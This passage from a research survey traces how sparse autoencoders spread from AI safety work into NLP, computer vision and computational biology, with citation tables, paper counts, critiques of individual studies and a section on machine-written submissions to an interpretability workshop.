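Only 17 of the studies, or 12 percent, have safety or alignment as their main topic. The share was 11 percent in both 2024 and 2025 and 14 percent in 2026, with no sign of a decline. Some of the other 121 may also have been motivated by safety, since a researcher who wants a better SAE for safety reasons may still write a paper purely about its design.

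At least 64 of the studies use or compare existing SAEs. With public collections such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a university group can easily download SAEs for a whole model and analyse their features without paying to train any. These collections probably did as much to spread the method as the papers that introduced it.

The survey has no breakdown by venue, but a hand count of its 134 references gives a rough one:

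| Venue | References |
|---|---|
| ACL conferences, workshops and journals | 51 |
| Preprints | 46 |
| ICLR | 21 |
| NeurIPS | 7 |
| ICML | 4 |
| Other | 5 |

The ACL venues have more entries than the three big machine-learning conferences (ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML) combined. Two of the five "other" items are Anthropic's web publications, *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*. There are no posts from LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

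These numbers don't represent SAE research as a whole. The list includes background works, and it has only 134 entries, so at least four of the 138 studies are missing. Searching the ACL Anthology favours ACL papers, and scholarly databases cover forum posts poorly. Even so, the 51 works at ACL venues suggest a change since 2024, when organisers there were struggling to interest mechanistic researchers.

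SAEs may have spread to NLP without many safety researchers moving there too. A count of ACL papers doesn't distinguish NLP researchers who have started using SAEs from safety researchers who have started attending ACL. But the vocabulary of SAE research has reached NLP venues. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026), from the conference of ACL's European chapter, compares how well SAE features and ordinary neurons separate concepts. Its abstract opens by describing polysemanticity as an obstacle to interpreting language models and doesn't mention safety.

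### More papers, and more of them machine-written

Counts of papers on mechanistic interpretability as a whole depend heavily on the source. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched for the term in Web of Science, a commercial citation database, and lists 9 publications for 2023 and 23 for 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) extracted keywords from papers at five AI conferences and found 13 on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The five conferences alone therefore had more such papers in 2024 than the search of the whole database returned. Their count nearly quadrupled from 2024 to 2025, while the total number of papers they accepted grew by 38 percent. Even so, the keyword appeared on only about 0.5 percent of the papers accepted in 2025. Both counts miss SAE papers that don't use the phrase.

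Submissions to the field's own workshop grew even faster. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) reports 143 submissions to the first edition, at ICML 2024, 320 to the second, at NeurIPS 2025, and 801 to the third, at ICML 2026, seven months after the second. The second edition also drew over 600 attendees, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third.

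Arditi and colleagues, the program chairs of the third edition, often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed, although they are experts in the subject. The share of submissions with a single author rose from about 9 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2026. The share from people who were first author on more than one paper rose from 6 to 19 percent, and one person was first author on six.

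The chairs screened all 801 submissions before review. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged suspicious abstracts, and software checked every bibliography for fabricated references. A chair then read each flagged paper. The chairs rejected 59 papers without review, only for incomprehensible abstracts or egregiously fabricated references, so 59 is a low estimate of how many had such problems.

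Pangram scores text on its style, so a high score doesn't mean the research is bad. A paper based on careful experiments would also be flagged if a language model had written it up in English. But the scores track quality to some extent. Over 90 percent of the workshop's spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged, while rejected papers had the most flagged text.

Paper counts are therefore a weaker measure of adoption. A paper used to be decent evidence that somebody had spent months learning a method, but an AI agent can now run the experiments and write the manuscript, so one person can produce several papers in a short time. Based on the chairs' rounded figures, solo papers rose from about 13 to about 200, accounting for more than a quarter of the total increase. Papers with two or more authors still rose from about 130 to about 600, which is 4.6 times as many, compared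 with 5.6 times for all submissions. Counting distinct authors or research groups would be safer than counting papers.

Counting only accepted papers is of limited help. The 2026 edition had room for roughly 200 posters but also accepted other good papers as virtual posters, so its acceptances aren't comparable with those of earlier years. Reviewers use language models as well. Half of the 2026 reviews had at least one flagged passage, and 17 percent were flagged throughout. For 24 heavily machine-written papers that received both human-written and machine-written reviews, recommendation scores averaged 1.38 points higher in the machine-written reviews.

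This has also happened outside interpretability. According to a comment under the chairs' analysis, single-author papers at the machine-learning journal TMLR increased 13-fold in one year, and the journal then limited how many papers an author may submit.

Citation counts have a similar problem. A language model writing a literature review will probably cite the most famous works, so machine-written papers may raise the counts for the six origin works without anyone having read those works.

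### Safety research outside the safety organisations

Conference records also show who does safety research. In 2026, a language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025, using their titles and abstracts. It put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then sorted the safety papers into 17 topics.

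The safety class has 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent of the total. Its share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 1.5 percent in 2023, 4.2 percent in 2024 and 8.3 percent in 2026. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457.

This classification counts safety papers, and many of the 657 have nothing to do with SAEs. An SAE paper that isn't about safety may be classed under explainable AI or even general capabilities. The number of SAE papers at these conferences could therefore be higher or lower than 657.

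The classification is more useful for its data on institutions. A program searched the first page and acknowledgments of each safety paper for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model checked the matches. In 2019, 5 of 9 safety papers (56 percent) named at least one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with full text available (16 percent) did.

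Nine papers are too few for a meaningful percentage, so the fall from 2019 looks more precise than it is. Across all years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers have a connection to a safety organisation. The share was about a third for the years before 2026, and by that comparison it has halved. Some of the fall may come from the list of organisations, since new ones that aren't on it count as outsiders, and the search missed around 10 percent of affiliations. But the number of connected papers grew 30-fold, so safety organisations are publishing more than ever, and other people's output is growing faster. In such a field, one would expect to see SAE papers from universities with no ties to these organisations.

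### Eight reference lists

The reference-list check for this field tests whether newcomers still cite the safety work. It covers eight papers from 2025 and 2026, chosen by title and intended to represent ACL venues and university groups.

Three papers study features that respond to a particular language. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found such features in three open models. Removing the top two for French, for example, made the model much worse at predicting French and usually affected other languages far less. The other two papers are *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) and *LangFIR* (2026).

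The other five deal with SAEs more generally. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) is about generating descriptions of features, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains features from the model's weights. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) propose new kinds of SAE. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents an interactive map for browsing tens of thousands of features.

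In the table, a dash means that the check did not find the work, so the totals are minimums.

| Paper | Elhage 2022 | Conjecture 2022 | Cunningham 2023 | Bricken 2023 | Templeton 2024 | Gao 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | yes | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* | – | – | yes | – | – | yes |
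| *LangFIR* | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
| *SAEVerbalizer* | yes | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
| *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* | – | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| *Beyond Token Scale* | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Marcílio-Jr and Eler | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Total** | **3** | **1** | **7** | **5** | **3** | **6** |

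All eight papers cite at least one origin work, but even if they were a random sample, that would be consistent with a true share as low as 63 percent. Three papers on nearly the same subject also provide less evidence than three unrelated ones would.

The two most cited works, by Cunningham and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, are the only two that appeared at ICLR. Both also provide practical training methods, so it's unclear whether they are cited more because they were formally published or because they are useful.

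Some of the credit has become routine. Deng and colleagues and *LangFIR* introduce SAEs in almost the same words, crediting the L1 penalty to Bricken and Cunningham or Huben and the top-k rule to Gao. Such passages credit the right people, but they are weak evidence that their authors studied the original papers. Ideas also change slightly as papers repeat them. Deng and colleagues cite Elhage for superposition but describe it as several unrelated concepts sharing one neuron, which is closer to polysemanticity, the observation that superposition was meant to explain.

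The check covers institutions and motives for only two of the eight papers. Deng and colleagues, from the University of Science and Technology of China and Sichuan University, published at ACL 2025. They want to understand how language models handle many languages so that others can improve this ability, and their introduction gives no safety reason. Marcílio-Jr and Eler work at the company Adaption Labs and at São Paulo State University. They address the problem that SAEs produce too many features to inspect one by one, and their main text never mentions AI safety. Both papers credit four origin works but leave out the safety motive stated in most of those works, a change of purpose that a citation count would not show.

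The change of first author on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues causes confusion here too. Marcílio-Jr and Eler list it twice, as Cunningham 2023 and as Huben 2024. *LangFIR* cites it as Huben 2023, and Lamsiyah and colleagues cite it as Cunningham 2024, so all four combinations of author and year are in use. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* cites a real paper on another type of SAE but lists its co-author Rohin Shah as "Rohin Sharkey" and adds a "Chris Riggs" who didn't write it. Sharkey and Riggs are surnames of co-authors on the Cunningham paper. Either a language model or a person in a hurry could have made this mistake.

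The earliest works seem to be the first that newer papers stop citing. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues cites four of the six origin works but omits *Toy Models of Superposition* and Conjecture's interim report, although it explains superposition in an appendix. It cites a 2018 BlackboxNLP workshop paper on sparse sentence embeddings as an earlier precedent for SAEs.

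## Computer vision: a second home with its own tradition of sparse coding

Sparse coding reached computer vision long before SAEs did. Olshausen and Field learned their 1996 dictionary from photographs, and vision researchers later used similar dictionaries to restore damaged images. Another line of vision research explains image classifiers through concepts that people recognise, such as stripes or wheels. The use of an SAE in a vision paper could therefore come from safety research, from computer vision itself, or from both.

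### From one classifier to the main conferences

The first SAEs for image models date from 2024. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) lists one in its references, released by September 2024, that decomposed the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. Chris Olah's team had begun mechanistic interpretability on that model. At the vision conference ECCV that year, Rao and colleagues presented a classifier built on SAE features from CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions.

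At least four more preprints appeared in February 2025. At ICLR that year, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presented an SAE for CLIP and used it to study what changes when people adapt the model to a new task. ICML 2025 had at least three papers on new SAE designs for vision, and NeurIPS 2025 had at least two, including *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025).

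SAE papers appeared in 2026 at WACV, a smaller vision conference, and at ECCV. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also lists one among its CVPR 2026 papers. The only ICCV example found for this report is a workshop paper from 2025.

These papers are examples, and no count of SAE papers in the full CVPR, ICCV or ECCV proceedings is available. On 6 December 2026, the Computer Vision Foundation's page for the 2025 CVPR workshop *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* listed 11 papers, two of which had "sparse autoencoders" in the title. The workshop also accepted a third such paper, on steering CLIP, but the page doesn't list it because it was in a track without published proceedings. A title search would also miss Rao's paper, *Discover-then-Name*, and the ICLR 2026 paper *Into the Rabbit Hull*.

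### Three papers and what they changed

An SAE needs almost no changes to work on images. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and computes an activation vector for each patch, much as a language model does for each token. Many vision SAEs instead use a single vector for the whole image, which is simpler but doesn't show where in the image a feature is active.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), who work with the natural-language processing group at Ohio State University, trained an SAE on image patches in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*. They kept the ReLU design of *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They used an SAE because some earlier methods gave readable features but no way to test whether these influence the model's output, while others could edit a model but lacked readable controls.

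With an SAE, a researcher can look at the patches that activate a feature, guess what it stands for, then change its activation and see whether the output changes as expected. They did this on several vision tasks without retraining the models. Their abstract gives no figures for the results. One SAE they released, for Meta's image model DINOv2, has about 24,000 features.

*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026), from Zhejiang University and Nanyang Technological University, changes the SAE training loss for models that handle both images and text. The researchers chose SAEs because single neurons respond to unrelated concepts. But in a standard SAE trained on the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a feature for a park bench could also be active on the grass. The standard loss treats each image patch separately, so it doesn't favor features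 that cover whole objects.

They therefore group neighbouring patches that the model treats as related, and add two penalties. Suppose a bench covers two patches. The SAE could describe it with one feature with activation 1 on both patches, or with two features, each with activation 1 on a different patch. The usual L1 penalty is 2 either way. The first new penalty takes the square root of each feature's summed squared activations. The total is √2 (about 1.41) for the single feature and 1 + 1 = 2 for the pair, so training favours using one feature for the whole bench.

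The second penalty compares regions. In its general form, it squares each feature's total activation, so one feature that is active on both bench and grass adds (1 + 1)² = 4 to the penalty, while two separate features add 1 + 1 = 2. With both penalties, the average overlap between a feature's patches and the matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594 (1 is a perfect match) in layer 15.

The third paper, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), covers diffusion models, which generate images, and image encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2. The team did most of the work at Intel Labs, with a co-author at Oregon State University. They studied vision models because SAEs were popular for language models but little studied for vision. To steer Stable Diffusion, they changed SAE features in its text encoder, the part that reads the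 prompt, so the method is closer to the original use on language than it first appears. Other teams work on the part that produces the image, and one 2025 method, SAeUron, uses SAE features to make a diffusion model unlearn a concept.

Their clearest result is for DINOv2. The classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, form a tree in which corgis are a kind of dog. Olson and colleagues looked for features that are active on all the classes in one branch of the tree and on nothing else. Of 491,520 SAE features, 479 (only about one in a thousand) covered more than 99 percent of a branch, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of DINOv2's own 61,440 activations. Some of these SAE features stood for whales, woodwind instruments or warships.

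The abstract also claims that SAE features improve accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images. The figures for DINOv2 are mixed:

| Test images | Accuracy without SAE (%) | Accuracy with SAE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs | 75.00 | 75.46 |
| Pencil sketches | 62.18 | 63.38 |
| Deliberately hard photographs | 58.19 | 61.83 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.15 | 66.31 |
| **Average** | **67.6** | **66.7** |

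The SAE helped on three of the four sets, but the loss on artworks was larger than the three gains combined. Accuracy rose in 5 of 12 comparisons and fell in 7 when CLIP and an older network, ResNet, are included, so the claim in the abstract is too strong.

Later papers have more practical aims. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) mentions studies that use SAE features to improve classification and to analyse why words written on an object can mislead CLIP.

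### Testing features without words

In language research, a common test of an SAE is to have a language model describe a feature from some texts and then predict its activation on others. Images have no words to show the language model, so Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cut each image into 16 squares and had another model caption each one. A language model reads the captions and activations for five images, guesses the concept, and predicts the activations for ten more. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

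Shuffling the captions reduced the score in one test from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the captions carry information. The scores also correlated with those of human volunteers at 0.62, but this result came from only 14 images and two features, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

Across 27 combinations of SAE, image model and dataset, average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The scores had little relation to the measures that vision papers usually report, such as reconstruction error. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough to show that vision features are interpretable.

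That seems right, but their low scores are weaker evidence against SAEs in general. Their ReLU autoencoders were hardly sparse, with about half of all features active at a time, and in the top-k ones about a fifth were active. In Anthropic's largest SAE, by comparison, fewer than 300 of 34 million features were active on an average token.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used existing human labels on photographs of birds. They found the features that best match a label such as "spotted breast", then used an image generator to change only that attribute in a photograph and checked whether those features switched on. This is a stronger test than matching alone, since a feature for forest backgrounds might match a label merely because birds with that attribute live in forests.

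The most worrying result from Klotz and colleagues concerns an existing score, designed by Pach and colleagues, that measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. The average score barely differed between trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* had reported a similar result for language, but with an untrained transformer rather than an untrained SAE. Liao and colleagues use Pach's score as part of their evidence, so the overlap figures are stronger evidence for their result. However, Pach and colleagues designed the score for single features, and Klotz and colleagues chose to average it over a whole SAE.

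Klotz and colleagues also found that larger SAEs often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edited photographs, so they recommend moderate sizes. Their largest SAE had 4,096 features, so this may not hold for much larger ones trained on more varied images.

### Ideas from the older tradition

Some vision researchers have changed SAEs by going back to sparse coding. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) replaced the encoder with matching pursuit, the method Mallat and Zhang published in 1993. An ordinary SAE picks all its features at once, whereas matching pursuit picks the one that fits best, subtracts its contribution, and then picks the next to fit what is left.

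The example from the start of this report shows the difference. The activation was (3, 4, 2), and its products with the six feature directions were 3, 4, 2, 5, −0.8 and −1.2. Without the offsets, a top-k rule with *k* = 2 picks feature 4 (product 5) and feature 2 (product 4). These two features point in similar directions, so the reconstruction includes the same part of the activation twice and comes out as (3, 8, 0).

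Matching pursuit also starts with feature 4, but then subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0), which leaves (0, 0, 2). Feature 3 fits that exactly, so the reconstruction is perfect. A trained top-k SAE would do better than this one, because it can learn offsets and encoder directions that avoid some double counting. But it still has to choose all its features in one step, so it has trouble with features that resemble each other.

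Costa and colleagues at EPFL, Harvard and the University of Alberta tested this on handwritten digits. Their version reconstructed the digits more accurately than four standard SAEs with the same number of active features. It tended to start with the shape of a whole digit and then add pen strokes. A different team, Chiaburu and colleagues, later provided useful support. In their comparison, it scored 0.28 to 0.43 with under 1 percent of its features active, while the ReLU version scored 0.15 to 0.35 with half of its features active.

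Some vision methods also start with named concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts from a fixed list, such as "yellow beak", and then classifies the image using only those concepts. With an SAE, researchers name the features after the model has learned them. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) object that labels added afterwards may be too broad, and they describe images with a vocabulary of words instead. Methods that start with named concepts can't find a concept missing from their list or vocabulary. Rao and colleagues combined the two approaches by finding features first and then naming them. The method in the Livermore paper at CVPR 2026 removes features of little use and adds some for concepts the user has chosen.

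### What vision papers cite

The reference-list check covers eight vision papers, four from 2025 and four from 2026. Besides those by Stevens, Costa, Chiaburu, Klotz, Liao and their colleagues, it includes *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026).

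This sample contains only papers in which the check identified at least one origin work, which breaks the rule that the list should be final before anyone looks at the references. The sample can't show what share of vision papers cite the safety research, but it shows which of the six works these papers cite and whether they also cite the field's older research. As in the language table, the totals are minimums.

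| Paper | Elhage 2022 | Conjecture 2022 | Cunningham 2023 | Bricken 2023 | Templeton 2024 | Gao 2024 | Older sparse coding | Concept-based explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevens and colleagues | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Costa and colleagues | yes | – | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* | yes | yes | yes | – | – | yes | – | – |
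| *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* | yes | – | yes | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Liao and colleagues | yes | – | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
| *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* | – | – | yes | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | yes | – | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Klotz and colleagues | yes | – | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
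| **Total** | **6** | **1** | **7** | **5** | **1** | **7** | **5** | **5** |

Four of the eight papers cite both older sparse coding and older concept-based work, two cite only one of these, and the check found neither in the other two. The sparse coding work ranges from Olshausen and Field to the k-sparse autoencoder of 2013. The concept-based work includes Network Dissection (2017), which matches neurons to labelled concepts, and TCAV (2018), which measures how much a concept such as stripes affects a classification.

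As in the language sample, the papers by Cunningham and Gao are the most cited. *Toy Models of Superposition* appears in six of the eight lists, compared with three of eight for language, but the samples are too small to establish a difference between the fields.

The way a paper introduces SAEs is better evidence of whether its team reached them through vision than a citation of Olshausen and Field. The origin works also cite the older mathematics, so a vision researcher could have found it there. Klotz and colleagues call SAEs "a technique first developed for large language models". Stevens and colleagues list the earlier work on language models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and write that they extend these ideas to vision. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces SAEs as a remedy for polysemantic activations in language models.

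Costa and colleagues discuss dictionary learning first and language models later. They credit a paper by Fel and colleagues with showing that finding concepts in a network can be treated as dictionary learning. The preprint of that paper appeared in June 2023, three months before Cunningham and colleagues released theirs. So at least one group in vision had the goal and the mathematics without the safety research. Vision researchers mainly took the SAE itself from work on language models, as a way to learn very large dictionaries with little compute.

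Stevens and colleagues' paper may be becoming the field's own standard reference. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows that paper's advice to test features by intervention. It also cites work on superposition and earlier interpretability research, so Stevens and colleagues' paper is not its only link to that literature.

Stevens and colleagues changed the title of their paper, which would make its citations awkward to count. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) cites it under the earlier title, *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, while *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) cites it under the later one.

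The safety motive is much harder to find than the citations. In their introductions, Costa, Olson, Liao, Chiaburu, Klotz and their colleagues write about trust, reliability, control, or whether people can understand the features, and never mention AI safety. Chiaburu and colleagues do cite the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, but only for a general point about understanding models. The word "alignment" is common in these papers, but it usually means a match between images and text, or between features and human concepts.

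### Who writes the papers

Some authors worked on explaining vision models before SAEs became popular. The clearest example is Thomas Fel, who, after the 2023 paper on concepts, co-wrote two of the ICML 2025 papers on SAE designs and, with Costa, the matching-pursuit paper. Klotz and Demir had already studied methods for explaining how neural networks classify satellite and aerial images.

Stevens and colleagues have a different background, since their code is on the website of a language-processing group. Some of them also work on photographs of animals and plants, so they had experience with images before they began using SAEs for vision.

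The check found no clear example of someone who trained in AI safety and then moved to vision. The best-documented personal link goes from vision to safety. Martin Wattenberg co-wrote TCAV in 2018, *Toy Models of Superposition* with Anthropic in 2022, and one of Fel's ICML papers in 2025. In a citation count, that last paper would appear as vision research borrowing from safety research, although Wattenberg had already contributed to both fields.

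## Computational biology: from preprints to journals, and credit passed through intermediaries

Biologists also train language models on sequences other than text. A protein language model takes a protein as a string of amino acids, one token each, and learns by predicting amino acids hidden during training. Genome models work on the letters of DNA, and single-cell models on measurements of which genes are active in a cell. All of these models compute activation vectors, so an SAE needs few changes to work on them. Bioinformaticians also use sparse autoencoders in the older sense, but the papers in this section use the method that came from research on language models.

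### Proteins, genomes and cells

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on all six layers of a small version of the protein model ESM-2. Each SAE turned 320 neurons into about 10,000 features (they give 10,420, probably a slip for 10,240, which is 32 times 320). They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons.

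This comparison overstates the SAE's advantage, because the SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. About a quarter of the features matched, against 14 percent of the neurons. The range of concepts is better evidence, since the features covered up to 143 and the neurons 15.

The matches also depend on a sensible but generous scoring rule. Simon and Zou calculated recall per protein region, or domain, so a feature gets full credit for each domain it finds, however little of it the feature covers. One feature fires on only two positions in a type of domain that is hundreds of amino acids long. It never fires in the wrong place, so its precision is 1, and it finds every domain of that type, so its recall is also 1. Under the usual method, which counts amino acids, its recall is 0.011 and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would be about 0.02.

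Simon and Zou ran a convincing control experiment. When they shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained new SAEs, no feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds still matched single amino acids. In language models, the usual quality scores had barely distinguished trained transformers from random ones. Biologists have an advantage in interpreting features because they can draw on decades of laboratory work to judge what a feature might stand for. But Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20 percent of the features, so Simon and Zou used Anthropic's model Claude to describe more of them.

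InterPLM came out as a preprint in November 2024 and in *Nature Methods* in 2025. Adams and colleagues posted the preprint *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* in February 2025 and presented it at ICML that year. A third protein paper, by Gujral and colleagues, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

SAEs reached genome models in the same February. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, released Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, and worked with the interpretability company Goodfire to examine it. Goodfire published *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025) online on 19 February. The company trained SAEs on layer 26 of the model, using techniques it had developed on language models. The SAEs used a BatchTopK rule, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can have more active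 features than a simple one. Feature 19,746 responded to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome.

Goodfire staff co-wrote the Evo 2 preprint. So did an Etowah Adams, apparently the first author of the protein paper at ICML, which would mean the two projects share an author.

The newer version by Brixi and colleagues (2026), *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, changes "modeling" in the title to "modelling", which can also make citation counts less accurate. The SAE's users are also hard to count directly, because Goodfire released it as *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which doesn't track downloads for it.

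Two later papers extended the work on genomes. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, at ICML 2026, reports that SAE features of Evo 2 were easier to interpret than the model's raw activations in 42 of 55 tests. Its abstract describes the use of SAEs on genome models as "unexplored", although Goodfire had already done this. *Hidden State Genomics*, a preprint from May 2026, covers all 24 layers of another genome model, Nucleotide Transformer v2.

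SAEs were applied to single-cell models later still. In March 2026, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) presented SAEs for every layer of two such models, Geneformer and scGPT. The SAEs produced 82,525 working features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. About half of Geneformer's features and 31 percent of scGPT's matched a known group of genes, such as those involved in cell division.

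The most informative result is that Geneformer seems to have learned which genes are active together, but not which ones control the others. Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on or off. If Geneformer had learned which genes a factor controls, suppressing the factor should change the features for those genes in particular. This happened for only 3 of 48 factors. Training the SAE on cells from more tissues raised the number to 5, but none of the original three were among them.

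Two other numbers in the paper are less informative than they seem. Kendiukhov reports that 99.8 percent of Geneformer's features are "invisible" to singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in data. But the comparison used only the top 50 directions in each layer, and each SAE had 4,608 features. Even if every direction had matched a feature, about 99 percent of the features would have had no match. Kendiukhov also describes 82,525 concepts packed into 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of over 70. But that total covers 18 layers, each with its own 1,152 dimensions. Within one layer the ratio is 4, which Kendiukhov set by choosing the SAE's size.

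| Work | Data | First public version | Later publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | Proteins | Preprint, November 2024 | *Nature Methods*, 2025 |
| Adams and colleagues | Proteins | Preprint, February 2025 | ICML, 2025 |
| Evo 2, with Goodfire | DNA | Preprint and web page, February 2025 | New version, 2026 |
| Kendiukhov | Single cells | Preprint, March 2026 | None found |

The two protein papers in the table appeared in peer-reviewed venues within about a year. *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity* were never published in a journal, so a biologist who wants a conventional reference for SAEs will find InterPLM easier to cite.

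### Five uses by other biologists

A second group of papers uses SAEs to answer narrower questions. Of the five discussed here, one is in a journal and four are preprints, so the move into life-science journals is still early.

The journal paper, *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, appeared in *Bioinformatics*. It is about nanobodies, small antibodies that are useful as drugs only if they withstand heat. Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026) fine-tuned ESM-2 on 522 examples to predict the temperature at which a nanobody unfolds. They then trained an SAE on the fine-tuned model and looked for the features that raised or lowered the prediction. The most important feature fired on an amino acid at a position already known to help stabilize nanobodies.

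They tested nine mutations with physical simulations, which agreed with the SAE-based prediction on the direction of the change in eight cases but agreed less well on its size. For one nanobody, the simulation favoured a mutation at position 41, while the SAE-based prediction favoured position 42 by a wide margin. Several of the top features were hard to interpret, and no laboratory experiment has tested the nine mutations.

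Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, changed the SAE to look for motifs, short stretches of a protein with a particular function. They added a penalty for features that activate at isolated positions, because the amino acids in a motif are usually close together. For each amino acid, the penalty is roughly the smallest difference between its activations and those of the next three.

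Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on five amino acids and 0 elsewhere. If the five are far apart, each differs by 1 from all of the next three amino acids, so the penalty is 5. If they are adjacent, only the last of the five and the amino acid just before the first add to the penalty, so it is 2. An ordinary L1 penalty would be 5 in both cases.

With the new penalty, the best feature for each of 270 known motifs had a median AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for a standard SAE. AUROC is the probability that a feature is more active on a random amino acid inside the motif than on one outside it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Picking the best of 40,960 features inflates both scores relative to a feature chosen in advance, but both SAEs had the same number of features.

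The other three preprints reuse an existing SAE or follow an earlier one closely. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for finding prophages, tested Goodfire's feature 19,746 on 80 bacterial genomes. The feature fired cleanly on the prophages in some genomes but was noisy in others. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional program scored 0.794. That is a good result for a single feature not trained to find prophages, but it doesn't justify replacing the conventional program.

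In *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*, Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck (2026) compared ways of removing false reports of structural variants, which are large changes in DNA such as insertions and deletions. They trained their own SAE on the same layer of Evo 2 that Goodfire had used. Classifiers using the SAE's features reached an F1 score of at most 92.4 percent, below the 93.8 percent that the reports scored without any filtering. A much simpler method, a random forest using 15 measurements, reached 95.7 percent.

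It was better at finding patterns. One feature fired mainly on deletions of Alu elements, sequences of about 300 letters that occur all over the human genome. Of the deletions that activated it, 98.7 percent overlapped a known Alu element. The SAE had as many features as input dimensions (4,096), whereas the SAEs in the origin works had more features than dimensions.

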